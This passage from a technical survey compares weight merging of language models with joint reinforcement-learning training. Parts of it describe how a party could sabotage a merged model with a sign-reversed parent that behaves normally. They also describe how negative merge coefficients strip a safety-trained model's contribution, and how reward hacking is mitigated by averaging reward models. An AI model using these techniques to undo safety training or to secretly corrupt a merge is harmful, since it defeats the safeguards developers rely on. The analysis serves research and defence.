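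These rewards don't conflict in principle, since a fast and correct program earns all of them, but the models could not always write one. On hard problems, models trained with a looser reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while models trained with a stricter reward wrote more programs with wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning without tools, at three of the levels with three seeds each. Raising the limit from inputs of 1,000 characters to the full tests cut time and memory failures from 17.3% to 8.7%, but raised wrong answers and crashes from 37.5% to 49.0%. The variation between seeds was much smaller than these differences.

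Zheng and colleagues then averaged the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one. As the strict model's coefficient rose from 0 to 1, one kind of failure smoothly replaced the other, and the merged models lay along the same frontier as the six separately trained models. This happened with the 7-billion-parameter model and with the 32-billion-parameter model, whether the larger model reasoned alone, used tools or worked as an agent in a terminal. For the 32-billion-parameter model without tools, the six runs took about 67,600 GPU-hours, so training only the two endpoints would save about 45,000.

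The evidence for the match is a set of plots. Zheng and colleagues don't quantify the distance between the merges and the trained models, or report how much the merges vary between seeds. The runs also have no preference weights to compare with λ, so the study bears on the front test but not on the coefficient test. One further run, which does correspond to joint training, gave partial credit for each level that a program passed. This amounts to training on the equal-weighted average of all six rewards, and the resulting model also stayed on the frontier.

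Merging also worked with coefficients outside the range between the two models. With a coefficient of 2 for the strict model and −1 for the loose one, the merged 32-billion-parameter model wrote programs that ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's, on the 141 problems both solved. More extreme coefficients eventually led to answers the system could not read. As with bone soups, a parent was not the most extreme model available for its own goal. These runs used no KL penalty. Shi and colleagues proved that merging can fail without one, but their proof concerns the worst case, and two models that differ only in how strictly their programs were tested are far from that case.

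### Merging tasks instead of rewards

In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) directly compared merging with joint reinforcement learning, but for tasks instead of rewards. All the models started from Qwen3-8B and learned to carry out digital chores in AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps. One specialist trained on easy tasks, another on medium-difficulty tasks, and a joint model on both.

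Merging task specialists is easier than merging two rewards. Each specialist learns what to do on its own set of prompts, so one model could do the best thing on both sets. When two rewards score the same answer, a gain for one party may require a loss for the other. Xie and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a complete answer usually includes some irrelevant material. If merging fails on tasks, it will probably struggle with opposed rewards too, but success on tasks is much weaker evidence that it can handle them.

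McClendon tested two merging methods, TIES and RAM+, but not a plain average. TIES drops small weight changes and keeps the larger change where the specialists moved a weight in opposite directions. RAM+ averages the changes where both specialists changed a weight and slightly enlarges the change where only one did. McClendon argues that both methods behaved much like plain averaging here, because the specialists had changed mostly the same weights in nearly unrelated directions.

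| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.539 |

None of the differences in task completion between these five models is statistically significant. The untrained starting model completed 6.6% of tasks. McClendon describes merging as matching joint training, within the limits of 168 test tasks and one training run per model. But the same test can't distinguish the joint model from either specialist, so it can't show that merging preserves any benefit of training on both sets of tasks.

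The share of checks passed is more sensitive, and on this measure joint training clearly beat both merges. McClendon warns against reading much into the result, partly because the ranking of the merges and the medium-task specialist reverses between the two measures. But according to the description of the training method, the reward was this same share of checks, so joint training won on the measure that all the models were trained to raise. The merges scored almost exactly the average of the two specialists' scores, which is 0.451. As on PKU-SafeRLHF, merging therefore did about as well on average as picking one of the two specialists at random.

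McClendon's task-by-task counts also give limited evidence on the choice test. The joint model completed 27 tasks and the RAM+ merge completed 26, but they had only 13 in common, so they behaved quite differently despite their similar totals. Two joint models trained with different seeds might disagree just as much, so the difference is not necessarily due to merging.

### How good is joint training itself?

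A merged model can match joint training and still be far from the best possible compromise, because joint training often falls short of it.

The PKU-SafeRLHF scores show this most clearly. The model trained at a helpfulness weight of 0.1 was both less helpful and more harmful than the model trained at 0.2. Similarly, the model trained at 0.7 scored worse on both measures than the one trained at 0.6, as did the model trained at 0.9 compared with the one trained at 0.8. A perfect maximiser could never score worse on both measures than another available model. Chance variation between runs or differences between the training objective and the reward models used for evaluation could explain these results.

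In another experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B jointly on helpfulness and honesty, which mostly agreed in the training data. At all five weights, the trained model scored worse than the starting model on both qualities. Its answers had grown to about 800 or 900 words and were full of repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a setting that discourages repetition, all five scored better than the starting model on both qualities. A soup would therefore have looked far better compared with the first set of answers than with the second.

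Conflict between the rewards can also hinder joint training. One step along μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂ changes the first reward by approximately

η(μ₁‖g₁‖² + μ₂ g₁·g₂).

If the gradients are opposed enough, g₁·g₂ makes the whole expression negative, and the first reward falls. Suppose the preference weights are equal, g₁ has length 1, g₂ has length 3, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Then g₁·g₂ is −1.5, so the first reward changes by −0.25η while the second rises by 3.75η. A drop in one reward while training improves another is called cross-objective interference.

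Interference isn't a mistake in itself. In the example, the weighted sum still rises by 1.75η, and a maximiser of the sum should accept a small loss on one reward for a large gain on the other. Ghari and colleagues object that joint training can give very uneven results when most of the rewards are similar and a few conflict with them. This doesn't show that training failed to maximise the sum, though it may be a good objection to using a weighted sum.

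The difficulty is more likely to come from noise. Near a good compromise, the two weighted gradients almost cancel, leaving a weak signal about how to adjust the model. Developers estimate the gradients from a limited number of sampled answers, and the errors in those estimates don't cancel in the same way, so joint training may wander or stop early. Training specialists avoids this problem because each one uses the full gradient of a single reward, and averaging their weights then produces a compromise in one calculation. This could explain why weight averaging, though cruder, sometimes does as well as joint training. But Xie and colleagues found the opposite effect in their question-answering experiments, where combining rewards made training steadier, apparently because combining the reward models corrected for their individual errors.

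A stricter check would be to continue training the merged model on the weighted sum. If its score rose quickly, the merge was not optimal, even if it had done well against joint training. Repeating the joint runs with several seeds and keeping the best model for each set of weights would also give a stronger baseline.

The table lists the studies by the test they bear on. None of them ran a full choice test.

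| Study | Models and training runs | Compared with | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | T5-large (three seeds) and LLaMA-2-7B | Ordinary soups, decoding and, for T5-large only, joint training | Front; partly coefficient | Bone soup beat the ordinary soup on all six pairs and came close to joint training or beat it |
| Ghari and colleagues | Proof for smooth, single-peaked rewards; molecules, DNA and text | Joint training and ordinary soups | Coefficient, in the proof | Frequent merging with λ = μ converges to the optimum; reported results beat both extremes |
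| Tsoi and Dönmez | Alpaca-7B, one seed | Models trained at five intermediate weights | Front, between close neighbours | Merges matched or beat most of these models but scored about the average of their parents |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion parameters; three seeds for some trained models | Six models trained with different strictness | Front | Merges of two models followed the frontier of all six, judging by plots |
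| McClendon | Qwen3-8B, one seed | Joint training on two sets of tasks | Closest to front, but for tasks | No detectable difference in completed tasks; joint training ahead on checks passed |

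## Why do some merged models fail?

Most of the merged models in the last section scored between their parents or above them. But a merge can score so far below its parents that two parties could not justify agreeing to it. This usually happens because of where training left the parents' weights, and the right repair depends on the specific problem with them.

### Parents too far apart

The clearest failure involves a simulated cheetah that learns to run. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) used two teachers, each a short program that compares clips of running by speed and low effort. Teacher A gives speed a weight of 0.6 and low effort 0.4, and teacher B reverses these weights. They trained a reward model to predict each teacher's comparisons, then trained a controller on each reward model, starting both controllers from the same initial parameters. They then averaged the two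 controllers and scored the merges by the teachers' true formulas.

The table gives the mean total reward per run over five repetitions. The two teachers' rewards combine speed and effort in different proportions, so their totals are enough to calculate the separate scores in the last two columns.

| Share of B's controller | Teacher A's total | Teacher B's total | Speed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
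| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 | 4,025 | −208 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 | 1,815 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 | 1,463 | −146 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 | 1,597 | −154 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 | 4,189 | −213 |

Adikari and colleagues do not list the parents' own totals, but the merged models' results are enough to show that performance drops between the parents. The equal merge lies halfway between the merges at 0.2 and 0.8. If performance held up along the line, the equal merge would earn at least their average from teacher A, about 2,380, but it earns 820.

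Conflicting goals can't explain this failure. The teachers' weights differ by only 0.2, and speed counts for so much more than effort that both teachers' rewards are highest when the cheetah runs fast. The equal merge scores lower than the merge at 0.8 on both rewards, because it saves 67 points of effort but loses more than 2,700 points of speed.

Adikari and colleagues also report a welfare score that gives two thirds of the weight to whichever teacher does worse. Their method scored 4,886, while the equal merge scores about 605 when calculated from its averages. The comparison is rough and favors their method, which picks the best run from a set of six controllers, but that would hardly explain an eightfold difference.

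Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if fine-tuning keeps the parent models in the same linearly connected region of weight space. The cheetah controllers started with the same weights, but each apparently had to learn to run on its own. Because a controller learns from the movements it produces, small early differences can grow until the two controllers run with different gaits. Averaging their weights may then not produce a working gait.

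The two rewards for Rame and colleagues' walking humanoid were further apart than the cheetah's, but both parents started from a policy that could already walk, and the soup came close to joint training. The comparison isn't controlled, because the robots and training methods also differed, and the cheetah's reward models may have made different errors. A direct test would teach one cheetah to run before making the two copies.

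Language models in a soup start from a network that has already learned most of what it needs, and reinforcement learning changes their weights very little. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* and found that its task vector, the total change in its weights, had a length of 0.78. If this covers all 8 billion weights, the typical change is about 0.000009 per weight. The cheetah result is therefore a warning about agents that learned their skills separately, and applies much less to soups of fine-tuned language models.

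Besides starting from a competent model, developers can keep parent models close by merging them repeatedly during training, as Ghari and colleagues do. Adikari and colleagues train six controllers together on different weightings of the two learned rewards. The controllers share a store of experience, and neighbouring controllers exchange weights. This gives developers a choice of compromises between the rewards, but it is closer to joint training than to merging.

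### The same behaviour in different weights

Two parents can also behave identically and still produce a broken merge. In a language model's attention layers, one matrix turns each token into a query and another turns it into a key. The product of one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. If a developer reverses the sign of every number in both matrices, the minus signs cancel in every product, so the network computes exactly the same thing. But averaging the original network equally with the reversed one sets both matrices to zero, which makes every product zero.

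Now average a network with its sign-reversed twin, giving the original a coefficient of λ. The merged query matrix is λW − (1 − λ)W = (2λ − 1)W, where W is the original matrix, and the key matrix shrinks in the same way. Every attention score is therefore multiplied by

(2λ − 1)².

A 90–10 merge keeps 64% of each attention score, and a 75–25 merge keeps 25%. An equal merge reduces every score to zero, so each token attends equally to all the tokens available to it. Shi and colleagues used this effect to damage a soup without changing either parent's behaviour.

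Fine-tuning from a common model is unlikely to cause such a reversal. The matrices would have to pass through zero, and changes of a few millionths per weight are too small for that. Symmetries like this one explain why networks with separate training histories merge badly, but probably not why an ordinary soup performs poorly.

They would matter, though, to two parties who don't trust each other. One could supply a parent model that behaves exactly as agreed but still ruins the merge. No test of that parent's behaviour would reveal this, so the other party would have to inspect its weights or test the merged model.

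The usual fix is to align the networks before averaging, by searching for the sign changes and reorderings of units that bring their weights closest together. Averaging the product of the query and key matrices would also avoid the sign-reversal problem, because the product is the same for both twins. But the average of two such products generally can't be split back into two matrices of the original size, so the developer would have to enlarge the merged model or accept an approximation.

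### Conflict and dilution

Even when the parents are close and aligned, their changes can get in each other's way. Merging two parents with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ moves the model away from the first parent by

−(1 − λ₁)τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

*USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides this displacement into shrinkage, which weakens the parent's own changes, and injection, which adds the other parent's changes.

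Suppose a developer merges three parent models, one helpful, one brief and one polite. The numbers below are the changes in four of their weights from the reference model, in arbitrary units.

| Weight | Helpful | Brief | Polite | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 2 | +6 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +6 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | +4 | +2 | +3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1.3 | −4 |

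Weights 1 and 4 each changed in only one parent, so averaging cuts the change to a third, which is called dilution. Weight 2 changed in opposite directions in the helpful and brief parents, which is called a sign conflict, so averaging partly cancels their changes.

TIES, which McClendon tested, is designed to prevent both problems. In this example, it keeps only the two largest changes in each task vector, which removes the helpful parent's −1. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. DARE, a related method, deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, so the parents' changes overlap on fewer weights.

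Conflict alone can do great damage. *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) added the task vectors of seven other image classifiers to a network that reads house numbers in photographs. The network's own changes stayed at full strength, so there was no shrinkage, but accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. Distance by itself is not the cause. Ren and colleagues found that moving supervised models towards another task's model made them clearly worse, while moving language models the same distance in a random direction hardly changed performance.

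These experiments merged models trained for different tasks, where the goal is to keep every model's skill. When two rewards score the same answers, a sign conflict may reflect a real disagreement between the rewards. Perhaps weight 2 rose in the helpful parent because raising it lengthens answers, and fell in the brief parent because lowering it shortens them. A value in between would then be the compromise the parties asked for, but TIES keeps only the larger change.

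If two rewards are exact opposites, their equal-weighted sum is zero for every answer, so the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model. Averaging two equal and opposite task vectors also gives the reference model. But if one vector is slightly longer, TIES keeps only that parent's changes.

TIES also breaks the link between the coefficients and the parties' agreed shares. A developer can multiply each task vector by its party's share before the sign vote, but in the example, weight 2 then stays positive until the brief parent's share is more than twice the helpful parent's, when it jumps to negative. Small changes in the agreed shares would mostly have no effect on a weight, but would occasionally reverse its sign.

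A zero in a task vector is ambiguous too. Weight 1 may be unchanged in the brief parent because brevity doesn't depend on it, or because its value was already right for brevity. In the first case the merge should apply the helpful parent's full +6, and in the second only part of it. The task vectors are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only them can be right in both.

Curvature-weighted averaging adds the missing information. For each weight, it sets the merged change to

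(λ₁F₁τ₁ + λ₂F₂τ₂) / (λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ measure how sensitive each parent is to that weight. Suppose that the helpful and brief parents merge equally and made changes of +6 and 0. If both are equally sensitive, the merged change is +3. If the brief parent is only a hundredth as sensitive, it is +5.94.

When F is the steepness of each reward, this formula finds the true optimum in the two-weight example from *Bone Soups*, which no single coefficient could reach. In practice, Fisher merging takes F from each parent's Fisher matrix. This is an imperfect substitute for steepness, since a weight can greatly affect an answer's wording without making it shorter. Fisher merging also treats each weight separately, although the effect of one weight usually depends on others.

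### What is particular to reinforcement learning

Researchers designed most of these remedies for models trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The parent models in a rewarded soup are usually trained with reinforcement learning, and two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about whether that makes merging harder.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, argue that it does. They examined three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of all weights each agent changed, and how many of those changes were to weights that neither of the other agents had changed.

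| Agent | Weights changed | Of these, changed by no other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Long-term memory | 54.3% | 47.5% |

Yuan and colleagues added only an agent's unshared changes to the reference model. This clearly improved performance on the agent's own task and hardly affected the others. When they scaled the same changes down to a third of their size, as an equal merge of three models would, performance on the agent's own task dropped sharply. So averaging weakened useful changes even though they barely interfered with the other tasks.

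Their remedy is RAM, a version of which McClendon tested. In the example with four weights, it would keep +6 on weight 1 and −4 on weight 4, but average +6 and −3 to +1.5 on weight 2. To make up for what an agent loses on the shared changes, it multiplies the unshared ones by

1 + r · min(ρ, α),

where ρ is the ratio of the agent's shared to unshared changes and r and α are settings. The reasoning is that if averaging removes a fraction r of what the shared changes contribute, the unshared ones must contribute that much more. Across 12 tests of coding, tool use and memory, the RAM methods had the best average and the top score on nine, even with the original specialists in the comparison.

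The formula assumes that every changed weight contributes about equally. This is a strong assumption for the coding agent, whose ratio ρ is about 15, because the weights changed only in this agent make up just 0.2% of the network. Without the cap α, those few weights would have to compensate for nearly everything else. The counts also depend on a threshold, because Yuan and colleagues treat any change of up to 0.00001 as zero. The typical change in Ren and colleagues' mathematics model is about that size, so weights counted as unchanged may often have changed slightly.

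Ren and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, and then merged the specialists in pairs.

| Merging rule | Supervised: average score | Loss | Reinforcement: average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
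| No merging | 65.1 | – | 72.2 | – |
| Plain average | 47.9 | 26% | 60.1 | 17% |
| Scaled sum of task vectors | 50.6 | 22% | 66.2 | 8% |
| TIES | 49.9 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |

(Ren and colleagues print smaller losses of 18% to 22% for the supervised models. They start from an average of 61.5, but the five scores they list average 65.1.)

Their main explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the weights less than supervised training does. On mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.50 after supervised training on outside answers, 2.36 after supervised training on the model's own successful answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Much of the reduction therefore comes from learning on text that the model would write anyway. The rest may come from the learning rule, which scales each change by how much better or worse an answer is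 than the model's usual answer to that prompt. Once nearly every answer succeeds, the weights stop changing. In another experiment, merging did more harm to models that learned only from good answers than to models that also learned from bad ones.

The evidence for less conflict in *direction* is weaker. Ren and colleagues multiply two task vectors weight by weight, keep the negative products and measure their overall size. Shrinking both vectors to a tenth makes this measure a hundred times smaller, even though their signs still differ on just as many weights. But small changes help in themselves, because the error from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the parent models.

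The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If models trained by reinforcement rarely conflict, the main harm in averaging them is dilution, and a rule that avoids dilution should help them a lot. In the table, replacing the plain average with TIES cuts their loss by ten percentage points, but that of the supervised models by only three. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five specialists trained by reinforcement from Qwen3-4B. Adding their task vectors in full gave an average score of 54.81, compared with 50.82 for a scaled sum.

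Much of the evidence for this argument comes from one task, logic puzzles, where the reinforcement-trained models' scores fell from 85.2 to 37.8 under plain averaging and to 64.6 under TIES. On the other four tasks together, plain averaging lowered their scores by only about 5%.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to rewarded soups. Ren and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check, so a model can eventually get almost every answer right. A reward model for helpfulness has no such upper limit. And with a KL penalty, even the ideal policy keeps some randomness, so its answers still earn different rewards and the corrections don't shrink to zero.

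Apparent dilution in a soup may be part of the parties' agreement. If two ideal parents were trained with the same β, and logits are linear in the weights, an equal average gives the best policy for ½R₁ + ½R₂ at that β. Adding both task vectors in full gives the best policy for R₁ + R₂, which is the same as keeping ½R₁ + ½R₂ and halving β. This preserves the balance between the parties but moves the result further from the reference model, so whether it is a repair depends on how far they wanted to move. RAM goes further and keeps every unshared change at full size or more, whatever the parties' shares, so the shares no longer control much of the result.

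### Opposed goals and negative coefficients

Some failures have causes that exist before the models are merged. Zhong and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science and coding. Merging the mathematics and coding models improved performance on both subjects. But when they merged the mathematics and science models, four different merging rules all produced models that did worse than the one trained only on the target subject. A single model trained on a mixture of the two subjects also did worse, so averaging can't be the only cause.

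They trace the difference to how far two models change the same weights. If the changes to a weight are *a* and *b*, their measure of overlap is

2|*ab*| / (*a*² + *b*²),

which is 0 if only one model changed the weight and 1 if both changed it equally. For coding and mathematics most weights were near 0, and for mathematics and science many more were high. This is a plausible warning sign, but two pairs of subjects can't establish a rule. The measure also ignores signs, so it would be just as high for two models that made identical changes.

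Their standard is stricter than the front test. A merged model that does worse than each specialist on that specialist's own subject has failed if the aim is to improve that subject. Two parties who merge opposed goals should expect this shortfall, because each gives something up. A soup fails as a merger only if some other model would give one party more without giving the other less.

Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 test a different limit. With coefficients of 5 and −4, the merged weights are

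θ₁ + 4(θ₁ − θ₂).

The soup made by Shi and colleagues lies beyond the first parent, on the side away from the second, at four times the distance between the two parents. Neither training run came near these weights, so it isn't surprising that the model's output broke down into repetition.

Multi-objective decoding with the same coefficients picks tokens by π₁ · (π₁/π₂)⁴. Both networks keep their trained weights, and the extreme coefficients are applied only to their outputs. Where the parents give the next token similar probabilities, as they mostly do on grammar, the ratio is close to one and the first parent's probabilities barely change. This probably explains why the text stayed fluent. Shi and colleagues also scored the decoded answers, and the table gives their results to one decimal place.

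| Coefficients of the better and the safer parent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −8.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 and −1 | −12.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 and −2 | −13.5 | 8.6 |
| 4 and −3 | −13.8 | 8.7 |
| 5 and −4 | −14.9 | 7.5 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, as expected with a negative weight, but more than half of the fall came with the first step. Helpfulness rose slightly and then dropped back. The scores therefore moved in the intended direction, but not in simple proportion to the coefficients.

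A merged agent with a negative weight on one party's utility works against that party, which violates Harsanyi's unanimity premise. Shi and colleagues conclude that unsafe behaviour doesn't require training an unsafe model, because a model trained for safety already contains the information about what to avoid. Anyone who can run both parent models can therefore reverse the safety specialist's contribution with a negative weight.

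Merges with negative coefficients can work, as they did in the bone soups of Xie and colleagues and the coding models of Zheng and colleagues. In both cases the two parent models had trained on similar rewards, so even moving several times the distance between them was probably a small change.

### Training parents to merge

If the problem lies in the parents' weights, developers can try to prevent it during training. Ramesh and colleagues add a short second round of training for each specialist before merging. This round trains the specialist to keep its original predictions on inputs from its own task and to return to the reference model's predictions on inputs from the other tasks. It requires only unlabelled examples from the other tasks, not access to the other specialists.

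This nearly removed the damage to the network that reads house numbers. Its accuracy was 94.9% with the seven other task vectors added in full after this treatment, compared with 41.0% without the treatment. On language models, the method improved on the best competing merges by up to 2.9%.

Some interference remained, particularly between house numbers and handwritten digits, which are much the same task. The objectives in a rewarded soup overlap in a similar way, since helpfulness and brevity apply to the same prompts. The parent trained for brevity therefore has no "other inputs" on which it could go back to behaving like the reference model without forgetting what it learned.

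Zhong and colleagues' method makes each parent less sensitive to changes in its weights, and it does not need separate inputs. Merging moves a parent's weights by some displacement δ. Near the parent's optimum, this raises its loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves. Sharpness-aware training can reduce that curvature. At each step, the developer looks for the small nudge to the weights that raises the loss most, then updates the model using the gradient at that point. The model ends up in a flatter region, where a nudge raises the loss less.

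Zhong and colleagues' version allows larger nudges for the weights that matter most to a merge. After a short warm-up, they record how far each weight has moved. The 1% that moved most in each matrix get the largest nudges, and the rest get smaller ones in proportion to how far they moved. They report the best results in all six combinations of target and source subject, on average more than four points above the model trained on the target subject alone. Merging mathematics with science now improved results in both subjects.

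Flattening both parents could in principle also work for opposed rewards, since each party would lose less when the merge moves away from its own optimum. But flattening only one parent would shift the best merging coefficient towards the sharper parent. Parties who want λ = μ to hold would therefore have to agree on how to train both.

On-policy distillation changes the learning signal instead. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model grades every token by how probable the teacher finds it. Training minimises the average of

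log π_student − log π_teacher

over the student's own text. Zhou and colleagues distilled each of their specialists into a fresh copy of the reference model and merged the students. The students were slightly weaker than their teachers but lost less in merging. For the five Qwen3-4B tasks under TIES, the students averaged 56.16 before merging and 56.19 after, while the teachers fell from 57.23 to 55.38.

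Merged students beat merged teachers in seven of eight comparisons, although every difference was less than one point. In the two tasks where Zhou and colleagues compared task vectors, the students' were about 30% to 40% shorter than the teachers', so closeness may again explain part of the benefit.

Zhou and colleagues also merged students with their own teachers. On coding, the merged model scored 41.24, compared with 37.18 for the student and 37.51 for the teacher. They take this as a sign that a student learns something its teacher lacks. But a merge of the five teachers alone already scored 41.23.

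Multi-teacher distillation replaces averaging. One student learns from all the specialists, so its weights don't have to lie on a line between theirs. Zhou and colleagues compare published results for this approach with their own merges on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model. The two multi-teacher students averaged 28.05 and 31.24 across mathematics, coding and instruction following, and a merge of all the students and teachers averaged 33.28. These figures come from separate runs with different numbers of mathematics samples, so they don't show that merging is better.

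Multi-teacher distillation has an advantage for merging utility functions that these averages don't measure. Suppose every teacher grades every answer, and training weights their grades by μ. The student then minimises the μ-weighted sum of its KL divergences from the teachers, and the optimal policy is the product of the teachers' probabilities. If the teachers are ideal parents, that product is exactly the merger the parties agreed on, in a single network.

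The student could even plan ahead if training penalizes each token for the disagreements it leads to later in the answer. If training scores each token only by itself, the student will learn the token-by-token rule, including its faults. Either way, the parties must choose μ before training and retrain whenever they change it, as in joint training, but they no longer need the reward models.

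## What happens when the reward models themselves are averaged?

Two parties can merge their reward models first and train one policy on the result, so there are no separate policies to interfere with each other. A reward model is the nearest thing in machine learning to a written-out utility function, so combining two of them is the most literal version of Dai's merger. But this is true only if the parties average the models' scores, because averaging their weights is a different operation.

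### Scores and weights

Averaging the scores gives

r(x, y) = μ₁r₁(x, y) + μ₂r₂(x, y),

which is the weighted sum by definition. It holds for every prompt, and the two networks can have different sizes and training histories. What remains to settle is how much one point of score is worth.

In a typical reward model, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the first answer:

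P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred, and a gap of 2.9 to a 95% chance. A reward model trained on a group whose members agree therefore has larger gaps than one trained on a divided group. Averaging the two models equally gives the united group more influence, even if its members care no more about the outcome.

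*DARC* (2026) handles differences in scale by normalising each reward model's scores separately for every prompt. It subtracts the mean score over the candidate answers and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. As a side effect, when there are only two candidates, every gap between their scores becomes the same size, so a party to a merger has as much say on a cooking question it barely cares about as on a medical question it cares about a great deal. Rescaling each reward once, across many prompts, would avoid this.

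Averaging the weights produces a new network with scores of its own. Suppose that a reward model measures some feature of an answer as *f* and multiplies it by an importance ω. If the first model's merging coefficient is λ, the average of the two scores minus the merged network's score is

λ(1 − λ)(ω₁ − ω₂)(f₁ − f₂).

Averaging the models' scores and averaging their weights give the same result if the models differ only in how they measure the feature (*f*), or only in how much importance they give it (ω). The results differ if one model detects and rewards a feature that the other neither detects nor rewards. For example, if *f* and ω are both 1 in the first model and both 0 in the second, averaging the scores equally keeps half of the reward for that feature, while averaging the weights equally keeps a quarter.

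### WARM

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced weight averaging for reward models as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get high scores without giving better answers. Its purpose was not to merge different values. All the reward models learned from the same comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which a larger language model, PaLM-L, made in place of people.

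Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models from a small version of PaLM, an older Google language model. The runs differed in data order, learning rate, dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) and starting point, which came from different stages of one earlier fine-tuning run. They ranked the models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries generated by other models, then equally averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten.

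Then they trained policies by reinforcement learning against these averages. In 79.4% of comparisons, PaLM-L rated the policy trained with the average of six reward models above one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate.

The judge was the same model that had labelled the training data, so the 79.4% measures how well the policy served PaLM-L's preferences, not people's. This suits the experiment, which aimed to recover one set of preferences from noisy copies. But the figure compares the averaged model with a single model, so it doesn't show whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues tested this separately. In reinforcement learning, a larger control model gave higher scores to policies trained with two weight-averaged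 reward models than to policies trained with the averaged scores of two models, though they tried score averaging with only two models because of the compute it requires.

### Why weight averaging ignores some errors

With ordinary labels, averaging weights and averaging scores gave nearly the same accuracy on the new summaries. The results differed when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary was marked as better. They trained two reward models on this data and compared the two kinds of average on four sets of examples.

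| Examples | Average of weights, compared with average of scores |
|---|---|
| Training examples with swapped labels | Much less agreement with the false labels |
| Training examples with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| Held-out examples of the same kind | Similar or better |
| Summaries from other models | More accurate |

Each reward model had memorised some of the false labels. Averaging the models' scores preserved much of this memorisation, while averaging their weights removed more of it. Weight averaging also removed a little correct information, as the second row indicates, because it treats a true detail that only one run picked up the same way as a memorised error.

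Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer selects features of the answer, and the second turns them into a score. Each training run learns to use feature *j* with probability p_j. The features don't overlap, and a run that misses a feature has zeros for it in both layers.

Now average a large number of runs. A share p_j of them reward the feature, so averaging their scores multiplies its strength, s_j, by p_j. Averaging the weights shrinks the feature by p_j in the first layer and again by p_j in the second. For an answer that contains all the features, the two totals are

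average of scores: p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

average of weights: p₁²s₁ + p₂²s₂ + …

A feature that every run uses has p = 1 and keeps its full strength either way, but one that few runs use almost disappears when the weights are averaged.

Five reward models might each give a summary 1 point for covering the main idea of a post. Because of a few false labels, one of them also gives 10 points for mentioning the writer's age.

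| Feature | Models that use it | Strength | Average of scores | Average of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main point | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer's age | 1 of 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |

Averaging the reward models' scores ranks a summary with only the writer's age above one with only the main point, while averaging their weights reverses that ranking. A policy trained on the averaged scores would learn to exploit the mistake.

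According to Ramé and colleagues, the factor becomes p^L in a network with L layers. This can't be literally true of fine-tuned models, because a deep network would then lose nearly everything that its parents didn't share. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts features that the common starting model already has, which means few of them are completely absent from one run. For small adjustments, averaging weights and averaging scores give nearly the same results, as they did with ordinary labels. The swapped-label experiment supports the direction of the effect but does not measure its size.

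Weight averaging also can't remove an error that all the runs make. If all the reward models relied on a summary's length, an example Ramé and colleagues give, their average would rely on it too.

### When the differences are real

If the reward models belong to different parties, the features that only some of the models use may be exactly what the parties want represented. Suppose a majority and a minority agree on shares of 80% and 20%, and each trains its own reward model. Both value accuracy, but only the majority values brevity and only the minority values warnings. In the two-layer model, with all strengths equal to 1, the merged reward gives these features the following importance.

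| Feature | Agreed weighted sum | Average of scores | Average of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brevity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Warnings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

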